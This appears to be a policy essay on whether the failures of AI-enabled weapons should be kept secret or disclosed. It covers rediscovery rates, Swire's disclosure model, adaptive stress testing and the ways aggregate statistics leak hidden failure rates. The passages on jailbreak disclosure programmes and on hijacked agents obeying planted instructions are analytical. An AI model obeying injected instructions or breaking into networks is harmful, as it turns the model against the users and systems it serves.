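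A good cipher stays secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A target recogniser falls well short of that standard. An enemy who captures its parameters can use them to compute attacks, and Wang and colleagues beat KataGo, a Go-playing program, without reading its parameters. A recogniser also has no equivalent of a key. An army that fears its cipher key has leaked can issue another the same day, but the owner of a leaked recogniser has to retrain it, and the new version may share many of the old one's faults.

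Kerckhoffs's principle is also easy to apply too broadly. It concerns knowledge of a system's design, whereas a failure finding shows how to break the system. An army that discovers a flaw in its cipher should stop relying on the cipher, but the principle gives it no reason to tell the enemy about the flaw first.

### Swire's model

Peter Swire, an American law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton White House, tried in 2004 to explain why programmers and soldiers disagree about secrecy. Programmers say there is "no security through obscurity", while soldiers say that "loose lips sink ships". According to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary of his article, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, whether disclosure improves security depends on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

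| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: the information is already out | Open source: publish |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep secret | Information sharing: tell selected defenders |

Swire's earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), describes a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The first trespasser falls in. The second has heard about the pit and avoids it, unless the owner has filled it in and dug another elsewhere. A hidden camera stays useful much longer, because a trespasser can walk past it many times without learning that it exists. The value of a secret therefore depends on how many attempts attackers get, what they learn from each one, whether they tell each other, and whether the defender can change the defence between attempts. Swire ranks these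 factors only as high or low, which is why Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) called the model "semi-mathematical".

For an AI-enabled weapon, the number of attempts varies from perhaps a few encounters a year between ships to the hundreds of strikes a day in the campaign against Iran. Whether a rival captures the weapon matters even more. When Swire put his argument to a mailing list of hackers, Dave Aitel (2004), a security researcher, objected that an attacker needs only one copy of a program to run it as many times as necessary. Swire answered that an attacker may have no continuous access to software that runs on somebody else's machine. His answer fits a weapon still in its owner's hands, but a rival that captures a working one can test it repeatedly, as Aitel described.

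Combat teaches an enemy less about the targets a recogniser misses than about its false alarms, so secrecy probably protects the blind spots for longer. Attackers may also share what they learn. A Ukrainian official said that Russia passes its lessons to China. The owner can change the defence by retraining the recogniser, but it can't choose where the new weak spots appear.

Most of this puts a fielded weapon in the military box, and Swire's conclusion about defenders supports that. Disclosure does most for defence when a product has many unconnected users whom its maker can't warn privately. An army knows who its gunners are and can order them to install an update, so it can repair a fault without telling the enemy and doesn't always have to choose between secrecy and repair. The argument is weaker when an army sells the weapon abroad or builds it on a commercial model, because other users'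 systems then have the same fault and no commander can order all of them to fix it.

### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Secrecy protects a weapon less if the enemy will soon find the fault anyway. The best figures on how often someone else finds the same fault come from ordinary software, and the two main studies have conflicting results.

For the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained private records of more than 200 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. A group that builds such tools had collected them between 2002 and 2016. Ablon and Bogart checked which of the underlying flaws other people had since found and made public. Outsiders found 0.87% of the stock over 90 days, about 5.7% over a typical year, and 40% over the full 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted no more than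 a year and a half. Nothing that Ablon and Bogart measured about a flaw reliably predicted how long it would stay secret.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected more than 2,600 public reports of mostly serious flaws in two web browsers, the Android phone system and a widely used encryption library, and counted how many of the flaws a second, separate party also reported. The overall rate was 12.7%, with 10.8% for the Chrome browser (195 of 1,798) and 21.9% for Android (77 of 352). More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. An earlier version of the paper gave higher browser rates, partly because it included duplicates that Google's automatic testing software generated by itself.

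Much of the gap comes from who was searching and what they were looking for. Companies pay outsiders to report flaws in popular products, so many people look in the same places, often with the same tools. The RAND group looked for flaws good enough to use in an operation, often with methods that the public hunters did not use. The RAND sample is also small, with usable dates for only 127 exploits, and nobody else can inspect it. Herr and colleagues could count a second report only until the flaw became public, which probably makes their rate too low. But some of their finders may have followed each other's work, which would make it too high. They reject RAND's figure of under 1% in 90 days, but accept that the two studies asked different questions.

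Neither study could count a spy agency that found a flaw and kept quiet, so both rates are too low as estimates of how often an enemy knows about a flaw. But anyone could download Chrome and test it at home, which a rival can't do with a missile. The RAND figure seems the better guide for an odd fault that only a red team would find in a weapon that nobody has captured. A rival may guess without any testing, though, that a weapon fails in fog or darkness.

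Ablon and Bogart add that rediscovery may be rare either because flaws are hard to find or because there are so many that two searchers seldom find the same one. If flaws are that common, repairing one protects the owner very little, because the enemy will find another. The same may be true of recognisers, since new attackers easily beat each repaired Go program.

### Cheap machine searchers

Both studies describe a period when people searched for flaws. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. The network had no deliberately planted way in, and the models succeeded in every completed run without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra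 ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429.

The test conditions were easier than an enemy would face. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. But other tests support the same conclusion. On FrontierCyber, a set of attacks on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Neither solved any in the top category.

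A rival that OpenAI denies access to its models can soon get similar cyber capabilities from open ones. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that models anyone can download trail closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, and that users can easily remove the open models' safeguards. The AI Security Institute cautions that its measurement of this gap does not predict whether open models will match the closed models' more recent jumps.

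For ordinary software, the 2017 rediscovery rates are therefore probably too low now. Weapons contain ordinary software, for example in their radio links, and the findings about their failures are stored on a network. Zero Energy followed many recommended security practices, so a contractor's office network may be no harder to enter than Zero Energy's, although a classified network with no internet connection would be. Easier intrusion makes it riskier to keep a secret for years. Herr and colleagues already cited the hackers who stole and published tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA), one of which made the WannaCry attack of 2017 possible.

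The effect on a recogniser's own failures is less clear. Finding one requires showing the recogniser images and seeing its answers. The owner can do that millions of times, and a rival without a copy can't do it at all, so easier search helps the owner more at first. The owner could use this head start to find faults before the rival does, but it would then have a long list to repair, and machine-learning faults are slow to repair.

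### Why a model takes longer to fix

Engineers can usually fix an ordinary software bug by rewriting the faulty lines. The recogniser that mistakes fishing boats for patrol craft in low sun has no such lines, so engineers have to collect or simulate many images of boats in low sun and retrain on them. Retraining also changes how the recogniser handles tanks and trucks at noon, and may make it worse at recognising trucks.

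Testers must therefore check the new version on everything. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than 1% of the time in one condition, they need 299 trials in a row without a failure (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). Twenty conditions require 5,980 trials. Simulation can supply most of them, but Woo and Lee's figures from real cars showed how far simulation can mislead.

The weapons in service then need the new version. Zhang and colleagues estimate that installation takes hours, which is reasonable for drones that return to a base, but a missile sealed in its launch tube may have to wait for its next overhaul. Herr and colleagues note that even owners of ordinary computers often delay installing repairs for months or longer, and attackers can still use the flaw during that time.

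The closest chatbot equivalent of a recorded weapon failure is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the model's safeguards, and there is disagreement about how hard jailbreaks are to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, report Google's view that fixing them takes long-term effort across several disciplines. They disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both views may be right, since a developer can quickly put a filter in front of a model without repairing the model itself. The military equivalent of a filter is a rule that a weapon may not fire on small boats in low sun unless a second sensor confirms the target. Such a rule takes a day to issue, but it makes the weapon less useful, and an enemy who learns of it could exploit it by sending small boats at sunset.

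In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue that AI researchers cannot assume that publishing their work favours defence, a belief the field borrowed from computer security. The balance depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It also depends on whether a good solution exists, how much effort defenders put into finding it and how hard it is to spread to everyone who needs it. Defenders do well in software because a flaw usually has a patch, which the maker can send to millions of machines. Many harmful uses of AI exploit people and institutions, which cannot be fixed with a patch.

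Their subject was published research, not weapon tests, but the same questions apply. A recogniser is harder to repair than a browser and easier to repair than a human institution. A single fault can usually be repaired, but the repair may be partial and slow to reach the fleet. A rival's army can certainly use a finding as simple as the time of day when a recogniser fails.

### Who decides whether to tell

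The United States already has a procedure for choosing between secrecy and disclosure when a government agency finds a software flaw that the maker does not know about. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials from intelligence, defence and civilian departments decide whether to tell the maker, who can then repair the flaw, or to keep it secret for spying and other operations. The charter that the White House published in 2017 generally favours disclosure and has officials weigh four groups of interests, or "equities": the security of systems that use the software, the flaw's value for operations, the effect on companies, and relations with other countries.

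The decision depends heavily on rediscovery, since a secret flaw that an enemy also finds leaves American users exposed. Herr and colleagues concluded that policymakers should re-examine the standards for disclosure, but they would not apply their rediscovery rates directly to the government's own stock, because nobody outside knows what is in it. RAND's figures are more favorable to secrecy. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observes that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, a process run in good faith would seldom vote to share what the NSA holds.

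Most of these calculations would change for a weapon, because the government owns it and can tell the contractor about a fault without telling the world. The choice is harder when someone else's system has the same fault. Suppose American testers find that a freely available vision model, used in both American and Chinese target-recognition systems, fails to detect targets under a certain camouflage. Washington could tell the model's makers, which would let both armies repair their weapons, or it could stay silent, repair its own and save the camouflage for a war. Britain faced nearly this choice with Window, except that it could not repair its radars first.

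Officials weighing that case would consider some of the same questions as in the software process, such as how many others depend on the component and whether the rival is likely to find the fault. They would also have to ask whether a repair exists and what happens if the rival's recogniser fails in peacetime near American ships. Although a recogniser that misses real targets gives the other side a military advantage, the case for telling a rival about a fault is much stronger when it causes false reports of attackers, because those could start a war. That holds even though an enemy could exploit the fault with decoys.

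The choice of members would matter too. In the software process, civilian departments can speak for the public that uses the flawed product. The users of a weapon are soldiers, so someone independent of the programme would have to speak for them. DOT&E is the natural candidate, though the Pentagon cut its staff in 2025.

### Faults that stay secret and unrepaired

Secrecy protects a weapon only while the owner uses the time to fix its flaws, and it removes much of the pressure to fix them. Swire argued in 2001 that government agencies, which face no market test, have strong incentives to keep more secret than is good for society. A programme manager whose budget depends on good results has a further reason to hide bad ones.

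Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe AI company programmes that pay outsiders for jailbreaks on condition that they tell nobody else. Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological and nuclear misuse bars participants from discussing even repaired flaws without permission. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models may therefore be reported to only one of them. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence that its model would explain how to build a chemical weapon. The company says that it takes such reports by email, but Barton-Cooper got only an automatic reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to change these programmes, so they are not neutral, but the contract terms they quote are the companies' own.

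Armies have the same problem, and they classify more. Ukrainian gunners reported that Excalibur shells were missing their targets and, according to a Ukrainian official, got no reply. An ally that has bought a recogniser may not be cleared to read why it fails, and its soldiers will go on trusting it in conditions where it fails, such as low sun. A warning would help them even when no repair exists, because they could look twice or avoid the condition, as North Vietnam's MiG commanders did.

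Under the embargo used in computer security, whoever finds a fault tells the maker privately and publishes it after a few months, whether or not the maker has acted. Since 1988 CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has taken in reports, passed them to every affected company and arranged the timing of publication. A military version could keep the deadline without making the fault public. If a fault were still unrepaired after, say, six months, a report would go automatically to the weapon's users, to allies who have the weapon and to the legislature's defence committees. More people would then know about the fault, and some might leak it.

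### What wins, and when

A rough calculation shows how much depends on repair. Suppose a rival has the same chance each year of finding the fault by itself. If that chance corresponds to a constant rate h, and the fault stays in the weapon for T years, the rival can expect to know about it for this long:

T − (1 − e^(−hT)) / h

The table shows the formula's results for the RAND rate of 5.76% a year and the Android rate of 21.9%, assuming that a repair takes one year and an unrepaired weapon serves for ten.

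| Policy | Time the rival knows, RAND rate | Time the rival knows, Android rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep secret, repair in a year | 11 days | 6 weeks |
| Tell the rival at once, repair in a year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Keep secret, never repair | 2.5 years | 6.3 years |

Repairing a fault in secret protects a weapon far better than disclosing and repairing it. But hiding a fault without repairing it does more harm than disclosing and repairing it once the weapon has been in service for about six years at the RAND rate, or a little over three at the Android rate. Both rates come from software, so the exact number of years is unreliable. Theft or capture would shorten both periods.

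Telling a rival about a flaw before repairing it can still be better for security in a few situations. The rival may already know about the flaw, as Russia did about GPS jamming, or may be unable to create the condition that causes the failure. Or only publicity may get the owner to make the repair. This is the usual argument for publishing software flaws, and it applies best to commercial models with many users. Otherwise, an owner that wants to warn a rival does better to repair the flaw first, although the warning could then come long after the rival needed it, because retraining may take weeks and refitting the fleet may take years.

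## Are methods for finding failures safer to share than the findings?

An owner that has to repair a fault before warning a rival about it could share its testing method in the meantime. The rival would use the method to look for faults in its own weapons, and the owner would not have to admit to any. Some of the Pentagon's test software is already free to download. How safe it is to share a method depends mostly on whether the rival can also run the owner's system or a good imitation of it.

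### A search for likely collisions

Adaptive stress testing uses a computer to search for failures in simulation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to ACAS X, software that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing ACAS X at the time. ACAS X is civilian, but testers could search a military drone's navigation software in the same way.

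Testers start with a simulator that contains the system under test and its surroundings. In this case it contained two aircraft, their sensors, and pilots who obeyed a first instruction after five seconds. Testers then choose which variables may change, which Lee and colleagues call disturbances. Here these were mainly the manoeuvres pilots made when they had no instruction to follow. A statistical model built from American radar records gave the probability of each manoeuvre.

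A search program picks the disturbances one step at a time. The encounter ends when the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, which counts as a failure, or after 50 steps. It then gets a score:

score = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … − d

Here p(x) is the probability of each disturbance. If the encounter ended safely, d is the closest distance between the aircraft, and if it ended in a near-collision, d is zero. (Testers can also add a fixed bonus for a failure.) The distance steers the search towards failures. The logarithms steer it towards the likeliest ones, because adding logarithms ranks encounters in the same order as multiplying their probabilities. With invented numbers:

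| Simulated encounter | Probability | d (feet) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, 300 feet apart | 0.1 | 300 | −302.3 |
| Near-collision after violent manoeuvres | 0.0001 | 0 | −9.2 |
| Near-collision after ordinary manoeuvres | 0.01 | 0 | −4.6 |

The program uses these scores for reinforcement learning. It begins with random choices, records how well each branch has scored, and revisits the good branches more often while still exploring some it has rarely tried. After 2,000 simulated encounters from one starting position, it outputs the encounter that scored best. Testers repeat this from other starting positions and sort the failures by hand.

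From 100 starting positions, the search found 18 near-collisions. When Lee and colleagues gave random sampling the same computing time, it found none. Some of the 18 needed manoeuvres that pilots hardly ever make. Others came from bad timing. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during a pilot's five-second delay, so the order to climb sent the lower aircraft up towards the other. With three aircraft, the search found 25 near-collisions in 100 starts, including some where conflicting messages led the software to tell all three to climb at the same rate. The developers already knew of that fault and were working on it.

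### A copy to practise on

The FAA gave Lee and colleagues ACAS X as compiled software, which they could run but not read. This was enough for their search program, which only has to start an encounter, move it forward, and get back whether it failed, how close it came to failing and how probable the disturbances were. Keeping a system's design secret would therefore not stop such a search.

Keeping the system out of a rival's reach would make these methods harder to use. The program ran 200,000 simulated encounters to find the 18 near-collisions. It kept returning to earlier moments to try different continuations, which it did by replaying the same random numbers. An army watching an enemy drone in combat sees far fewer encounters and can't rewind any of them.

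Sharing a method for finding failures would certainly help a rival test its own weapons, because an army can always get copies of those. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) makes the same point about industry, where any manufacturer can use its framework to test the sensors or decision software of its own vehicle in simulation. But an official handover would help a rival only a little, because researchers have published on adaptive stress testing since 2015.

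A rival without a copy of the sharer's weapon has to use the method on a stand-in, such as its own recogniser or a public model, and hope that the failures carry over. Take the earlier example of 200 candidate countermeasures, of which one works. Suppose searching the stand-in gives the rival a shortlist of 20, with a 50% chance that it includes the one that works. If the rival tries the shortlist first, it needs about 60 attempts on average, compared with about 100 without the method and one with the finding. With an 80% chance, the average falls to about 30. If the stand-in is so unlike the weapon that the shortlist is no better than random, the average stays at about 100. On these numbers, the method can save the rival many attempts, but the rival still needs far more than it would with the finding.

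The method is also less useful to an attacker because it looks for the most likely failures. Those are what an owner worried about accidents wants to find, while an attacker wants failures that are easy to cause. A near-collision that depends on an ordinary turn at exactly the wrong second may happen often enough to worry a regulator and still be very hard to cause on purpose.

Lee and colleagues also describe a version of the method that would be more useful to an enemy. It runs two systems side by side and looks for conditions in which one fails and the other does not. They used it to check whether ACAS X was worse in any situation than TCAS, the older system it was replacing. Searching from 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 encounters that ended in a near-collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS, and 39 that ended in one with TCAS but not with ACAS X. An army with a captured enemy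 weapon could use the same comparison to find the conditions in which that weapon fails and its own works.

### Models that anyone can download

A rival that knows how to search for failures can't apply the method to a classified recogniser on a classified sensor, because it has nothing to run it on. It has far more to work with if an army builds an intelligence tool on an open-weight model. The developer of such a model publishes its parameters, so anyone can modify it and run it on their own computers as often as they like. The rival can then produce many of the failure findings itself, and the army gains little by keeping its own findings secret.

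The army can still keep secret what it has added, such as further training on its own data, its instructions to the model, and the sensors and databases it has connected. Probably only some of the public model's failures will survive the further training, and the rival has to guess which ones, while the army can find out.

The rival also has to know which model the army uses. In *Embrace Open-Source Military Research to Win the AI Competition* (2019), Jasmin Léveillé, then at RAND, argued that the Pentagon should publish algorithms and some of its data, and that hiding how it intends to use a technology matters more than hiding the technical details. Léveillé's evidence was that the best public algorithms perform about equally well. In a 2017 image-recognition contest, 29 of 38 entries were more than 95% accurate. In a contest to fool image classifiers, the top five of 91 entries scored between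 75% and 78%. A secret team would therefore be unlikely to do much better, and a rival would gain little from reading its code.

That is a good argument for sharing general methods of attack and testing, since everyone's methods are about equally good. It does not apply to findings, because a finding concerns one system and there is no public contest to find that system's faults. Léveillé also assumed that the Pentagon would update its fielded systems quickly enough to withstand the latest known attacks, which it may not do.

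A tester who has both the model and a method may still miss failures. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report on Chinese models that their behaviour and security properties can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. An owner with better testers than its rival could therefore have findings worth keeping secret, even about a model that both can download.

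### American tests of Chinese models

The United States has repeatedly published test results on a rival country's AI. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks) built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware in a simulated environment. With a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

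Publishing these failure findings probably helped attackers very little, because the jailbreak was already common and anyone could download the model and try it. Publication did help users, because nobody could have warned them all privately. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Chinese open-weight models are already in wide use across the American economy, and much of that use is hard to track.

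Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described CAISI's DeepSeek report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that it showed American dominance. DeepSeek's engineers could still read the results and work on the faults, just as they could have after a friendly warning from Washington. But CAISI used private benchmarks as well as public ones, and outsiders can't rerun a private test to check a repair. Published scores are also hard to compare over time. NIST (2025) later ran a censorship test with more questions and warned that its scores were not directly comparable with those in the DeepSeek report.

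Some of the later evaluations mostly measured ability. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put that open-weight model about eight months behind the frontier. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models, according to Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. A low hacking score gives an enemy no way to make the model fail, although it shows Moonshot how far its model trails the leading American ones.

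The choice would be harder if a Chinese model were also a military component. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. The House Homeland Security Committee devotes an annex of its report to Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). If the PLA used GLM-5.2, Washington would have to decide whether to disclose a serious weakness in it, just as it would with a flaw in a vision model that both armies use. But in this case, American companies relying on the model would also need the warning.

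### What the Pentagon published and what it kept

The United States shares its software for testing AI more openly than the secrecy around its test results would suggest. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* lists the tools made available by the programme of the same name (GARD), which developed defences for AI against deliberate deception. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which began at IBM, gives developers standard attacks to try on their own models, along with defences. The Armory platform lets testers measure how well a system withstands attack. The release also included training materials and a set of images for practising attacks.

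The programme's manager, Bruce Draper, explained the policy in the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 6*. All GARD research was open to everyone, and he said it was "not a uniquely American project". He was thinking mainly of civilian systems. An enemy who could make self-driving cars crash could paralyse a city without attacking a military target, and since countries buy software from each other, safe American software is of little use if it has to work with unsafe foreign software. The tools can also be used for attack, but he wanted people to have defences before large-scale attacks began.

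DARPA treated weapons somewhat differently. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* reported that a related programme would focus more specifically on the military. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), DARPA also gave tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which could customise them for military use.

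CDAO's collection of test tools is the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, or JATIC. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), a set of public slides, lists 11 tools, of which five were already open source. Testers needed an email address from the military, the government or an affiliated research centre to get the current versions. The company Two Six Technologies had started JATIC's version of Armory as a copy of the public one and kept it on a closed server because CDAO had not yet settled its open-source policy. Two Six Labs' *Armory open-source strategy* (2023) then proposed publishing the new version but keeping private planning notes on JATIC's server.

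By 2026, the code of the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) was public, but some of the military images used with it, and the results from them, were closed. Kitware develops this JATIC tool, which alters images to imitate changes in the sensor or the environment so that testers can see when a recogniser starts to fail. The 2024 slides did not mark it as open source, but Kitware's *Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK)* is now a public code repository. In March 2026 Kitware presented its engineers' results from using the tool on operational data, and Kitware's *NAML 2026* (2026) lists that talk as part of a restricted session. NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026) names the tool's public test images and marks some of its maritime and wide-area overhead images as non-public.

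Since Chinese testers can already download these tools, Washington would give up little by offering them to Beijing and would get little in return. It could still offer help in using them, such as joint exercises or advice from experienced testers.

### Judging the risks of joint work

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues see more danger in that kind of help. Their 2025 paper, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considers four risks: that joint work advances dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, that it helps the rival more than oneself, that it exposes sensitive information, and that it gives the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They judge that rivals could cooperate more easily on shared protocols and on research into verifying claims about AI systems than on infrastructure or evaluations.

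They also distinguish evaluation methods from the software used to run evaluations. A method can include techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, which a rival could use to make its own models more capable. A rival trying to build a dangerous capability could also use the method to measure its progress. A general software framework for running tests probably carries neither risk. As a historical example, they cite Permissive Action Links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The United States shared basic designs for these devices with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, when they were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

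Bucknall and colleagues analyse AI safety in general, not weapons, and base their ranking on reasoning about each area rather than on measurements. The distinction between software and methods matches the Pentagon's practice well, but their advice on evaluations suits weapons less well. They suggest that rivals can avoid exposing secrets by working on harmless subjects, such as whether a model produces biased content, but a target recogniser's failures are almost inherently sensitive.

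An army receiving a test tool would worry about backdoors at least as much as the army giving it. Test software detects what goes wrong with the system it tests, so a doctored version could record those failures for its maker. Open code makes such tampering easier to spot. Only Two Six's own staff can approve changes to Armory, which protects American users, but a Chinese tester would have to trust Two Six or read the code.

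### When the method gives the finding away

All of this assumes that a tool carries no knowledge of any particular weapon. Adaptive stress testing, as Lee and colleagues published it, comes close, because every designer of a collision warning system knows that aircraft should stay apart. But such knowledge can enter their method in places, starting with the score, where testers can add points for approaching situations they believe are dangerous. The title of *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) describes one way of doing this. If a navy shared a search program that gave extra points for low sun and small boats, a reader of the code would learn that the navy's recogniser probably has trouble with small boats when the sun is low, even though the program contains no test results.

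The sharer could remove such hints, though the search would then be slower. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) simulated a self-driving car and a crossing pedestrian, and found failures without telling the search program even how far apart the two were. Other search programs found no failures in the same scenarios. This was only a simple traffic simulation, but it suggests that a shared tool can be useful without containing its owner's suspicions.

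The model of disturbances is also revealing. Radar records of civilian air traffic are harmless, but the military equivalent would describe the weather, ranges and sensor noise that the owner expects its weapon to meet. NRTK raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Its default settings assume an ordinary colour camera, so users with infrared or radar sensors have to enter their own values. A copy containing those values would reveal information about the user's sensors that the public tool does not.

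Example files can disclose a finding outright. The search by Lee and colleagues outputs a list of the random numbers that lead to a failure, and anyone with the same simulator and the same system can replay it. The list is meaningless without the system, so it would be safe to ship with a tool for testing a secret weapon, provided that nobody captured the weapon. For a tool built on an open-weight model, the same kind of file would be a working attack. Test images are worse, because an enemy can see the conditions they show, such as a boat at sunset, without having the system.

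Even the choice of what to include in a public tool can reveal something about its owner's worries. HEART, another JATIC library, is a selection from ART adapted to the Pentagon's needs, so a rival can see which kinds of attack the Pentagon considers worth testing. NRTK's public documentation mentions an effect that imitates water droplets on a lens, developed for maritime and aerial images. A rival could easily have guessed that droplets were a concern, and the documentation does not reveal how badly any detector did. But a less predictable effect, added a week after a trial, would be a useful clue. Two Six wrote that people watching Armory's public repository would be able to follow its development daily. An owner worried about such clues could publish new versions only at fixed intervals, combining several months of changes in each.

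## Does removing detail or combining results make failure data safe to share?

An owner that wants to warn a rival can share only part of its failure record. It can leave out the weapon's name, describe the conditions of the failure loosely, or publish one figure that combines hundreds of tests. Each of these steps makes the data less useful to honest readers as well as enemies, and some hurt honest readers more. Someone who collects several combined figures can also sometimes work out the numbers that went into them.

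### Five versions of one finding

Suppose testers record that version 4 of the recogniser on an invented weapon, a coastal drone, mistook fishing boats for patrol craft in 400 of 500 trials with the sun close to the horizon. Its confidence stayed above 90%, probably because its developers had trained it almost entirely on images taken around noon. The owner could release this record in five ways.

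| What the owner releases | What an attacker gains | What an honest recipient learns |
|---|---|---|
| The full finding | The condition, the error, its rate and its cause, for a known weapon | What to test in its own weapons, and which later accidents to believe |
| The finding without the weapon's name | The same, once it guesses the weapon | What to test, but not whose accidents to believe |
| The class of condition ("unusual lighting") | A shorter list of things to try | Where to look first in its own weapons |
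| The overall failure rate ("1.79%") | A rough idea of how often the weapon fails unprovoked | A benchmark, if it knows the test conditions |
| A statement that a weakness exists | A reason to search, if it had doubted there was anything to find | A reason for caution |

Removing a weapon's name from failure data gives it limited protection. An enemy who knows that some coastal drone shoots at fishing boats at sunset can send out old boats at sunset without knowing which drone is overhead. If the owner flies three types and the trick works on one, the enemy loses only a few evenings on the others. The name matters more when the trick is expensive or the owner has dozens of systems, but other details can reveal it. A foreign analyst who followed Air Force contracts might have identified the missile-spotting program from Major General Simpson's account, though Simpson never named it.

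The recipient can still run the right test on its own weapons, so the missing detail matters little for engineering. It matters more after an incident at sea. If a drone fires on a fishing boat a year later and its owner claims it malfunctioned, the recipient can't tell whether the warning concerned that drone, so the claim is harder to check.

Sharing only the class of condition in which a system fails looks like the best compromise. Even if this narrows the earlier list of 200 countermeasures to 20, an enemy still has to try them in the field against somebody else's weapon. The recipient can test its own recogniser under 20 lighting conditions in simulation, perhaps within days, so the information is more useful to a reader with a system to test. That advantage disappears if the enemy has captured a copy of the weapon, because it can then run the 20 tests just as quickly.

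The hint about unusual lighting is also weak evidence that a shooting was an accident. The full finding could raise a government's estimate of that chance from 20% to 71%. Unusual lighting covers dawn, dusk, night, fog and glare, so it would also fit many deliberate attacks. If 60% of accidents and 30% of deliberate attacks happened in unusual lighting, the hint would raise the estimate only to 33%.

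An overall failure rate doesn't identify a fault that the recipient could repair. The recipient can compare the rate with its own, but the comparison is useful only if both sides tested in similar conditions, because the same weapon can score very differently in two trials.

### What two combined figures give away

Suppose the owner of the coastal drone releases only overall failure rates, and releases two. In the first set of tests, 1% of the trials took place in low sun, and the drone failed in 1.79% of all trials. In a later set with the same software, 10% took place in low sun, and it failed in 8.9%. Neither report gives a rate for low sun. Call that rate a, and the rate in all other conditions b:

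0.01a + 0.99b = 0.0179

0.10a + 0.90b = 0.089

Multiplying the first equation by ten and subtracting the second leaves 9b = 0.09, so b is 1%. Putting that into the first equation gives a = 80%, so a reader can work out by hand the figure that the owner removed.

The reader needs to know the share of low-sun trials in each set, but an owner may protect the failure rates and overlook the test schedule. Flight notices, a photograph of a test range or a remark about "more dusk sorties this year" could be enough to estimate that share. Chance variation in real tests would make the answer less exact than the algebra suggests. With 1,000 trials per report, the reader's estimate of the low-sun failure rate would usually fall between 67% and 93%, which is close enough for an enemy planning a trick.

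The owner could also withhold the test mix. But an honest recipient who saw the failure rate rise fivefold might then conclude that the weapon had got worse, when only the tests had changed.

Running totals leak information in a simpler way. If a testing office reports 9 failures in 500 trials through June and 49 failures in 550 trials through July, then July had 40 failures in 50 trials. Anyone who knows what was different about the July trials can infer what probably caused the failures.

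Most weapons have more than one difficult condition. Each report supplies one equation, so an attacker with 20 unknown failure rates needs about 20 reports with different mixes of conditions, or fewer if it can assume that most conditions cause no trouble. The reports must also describe the same system. If the owner retrains a recogniser every month but reports on it once a year, two reports will rarely describe the same version. Hardware changes slowly, as the MiG-21 did, so a series of annual figures reveals more about an airframe or a gun than about an AI model.

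### Rebuilding a database from its statistics

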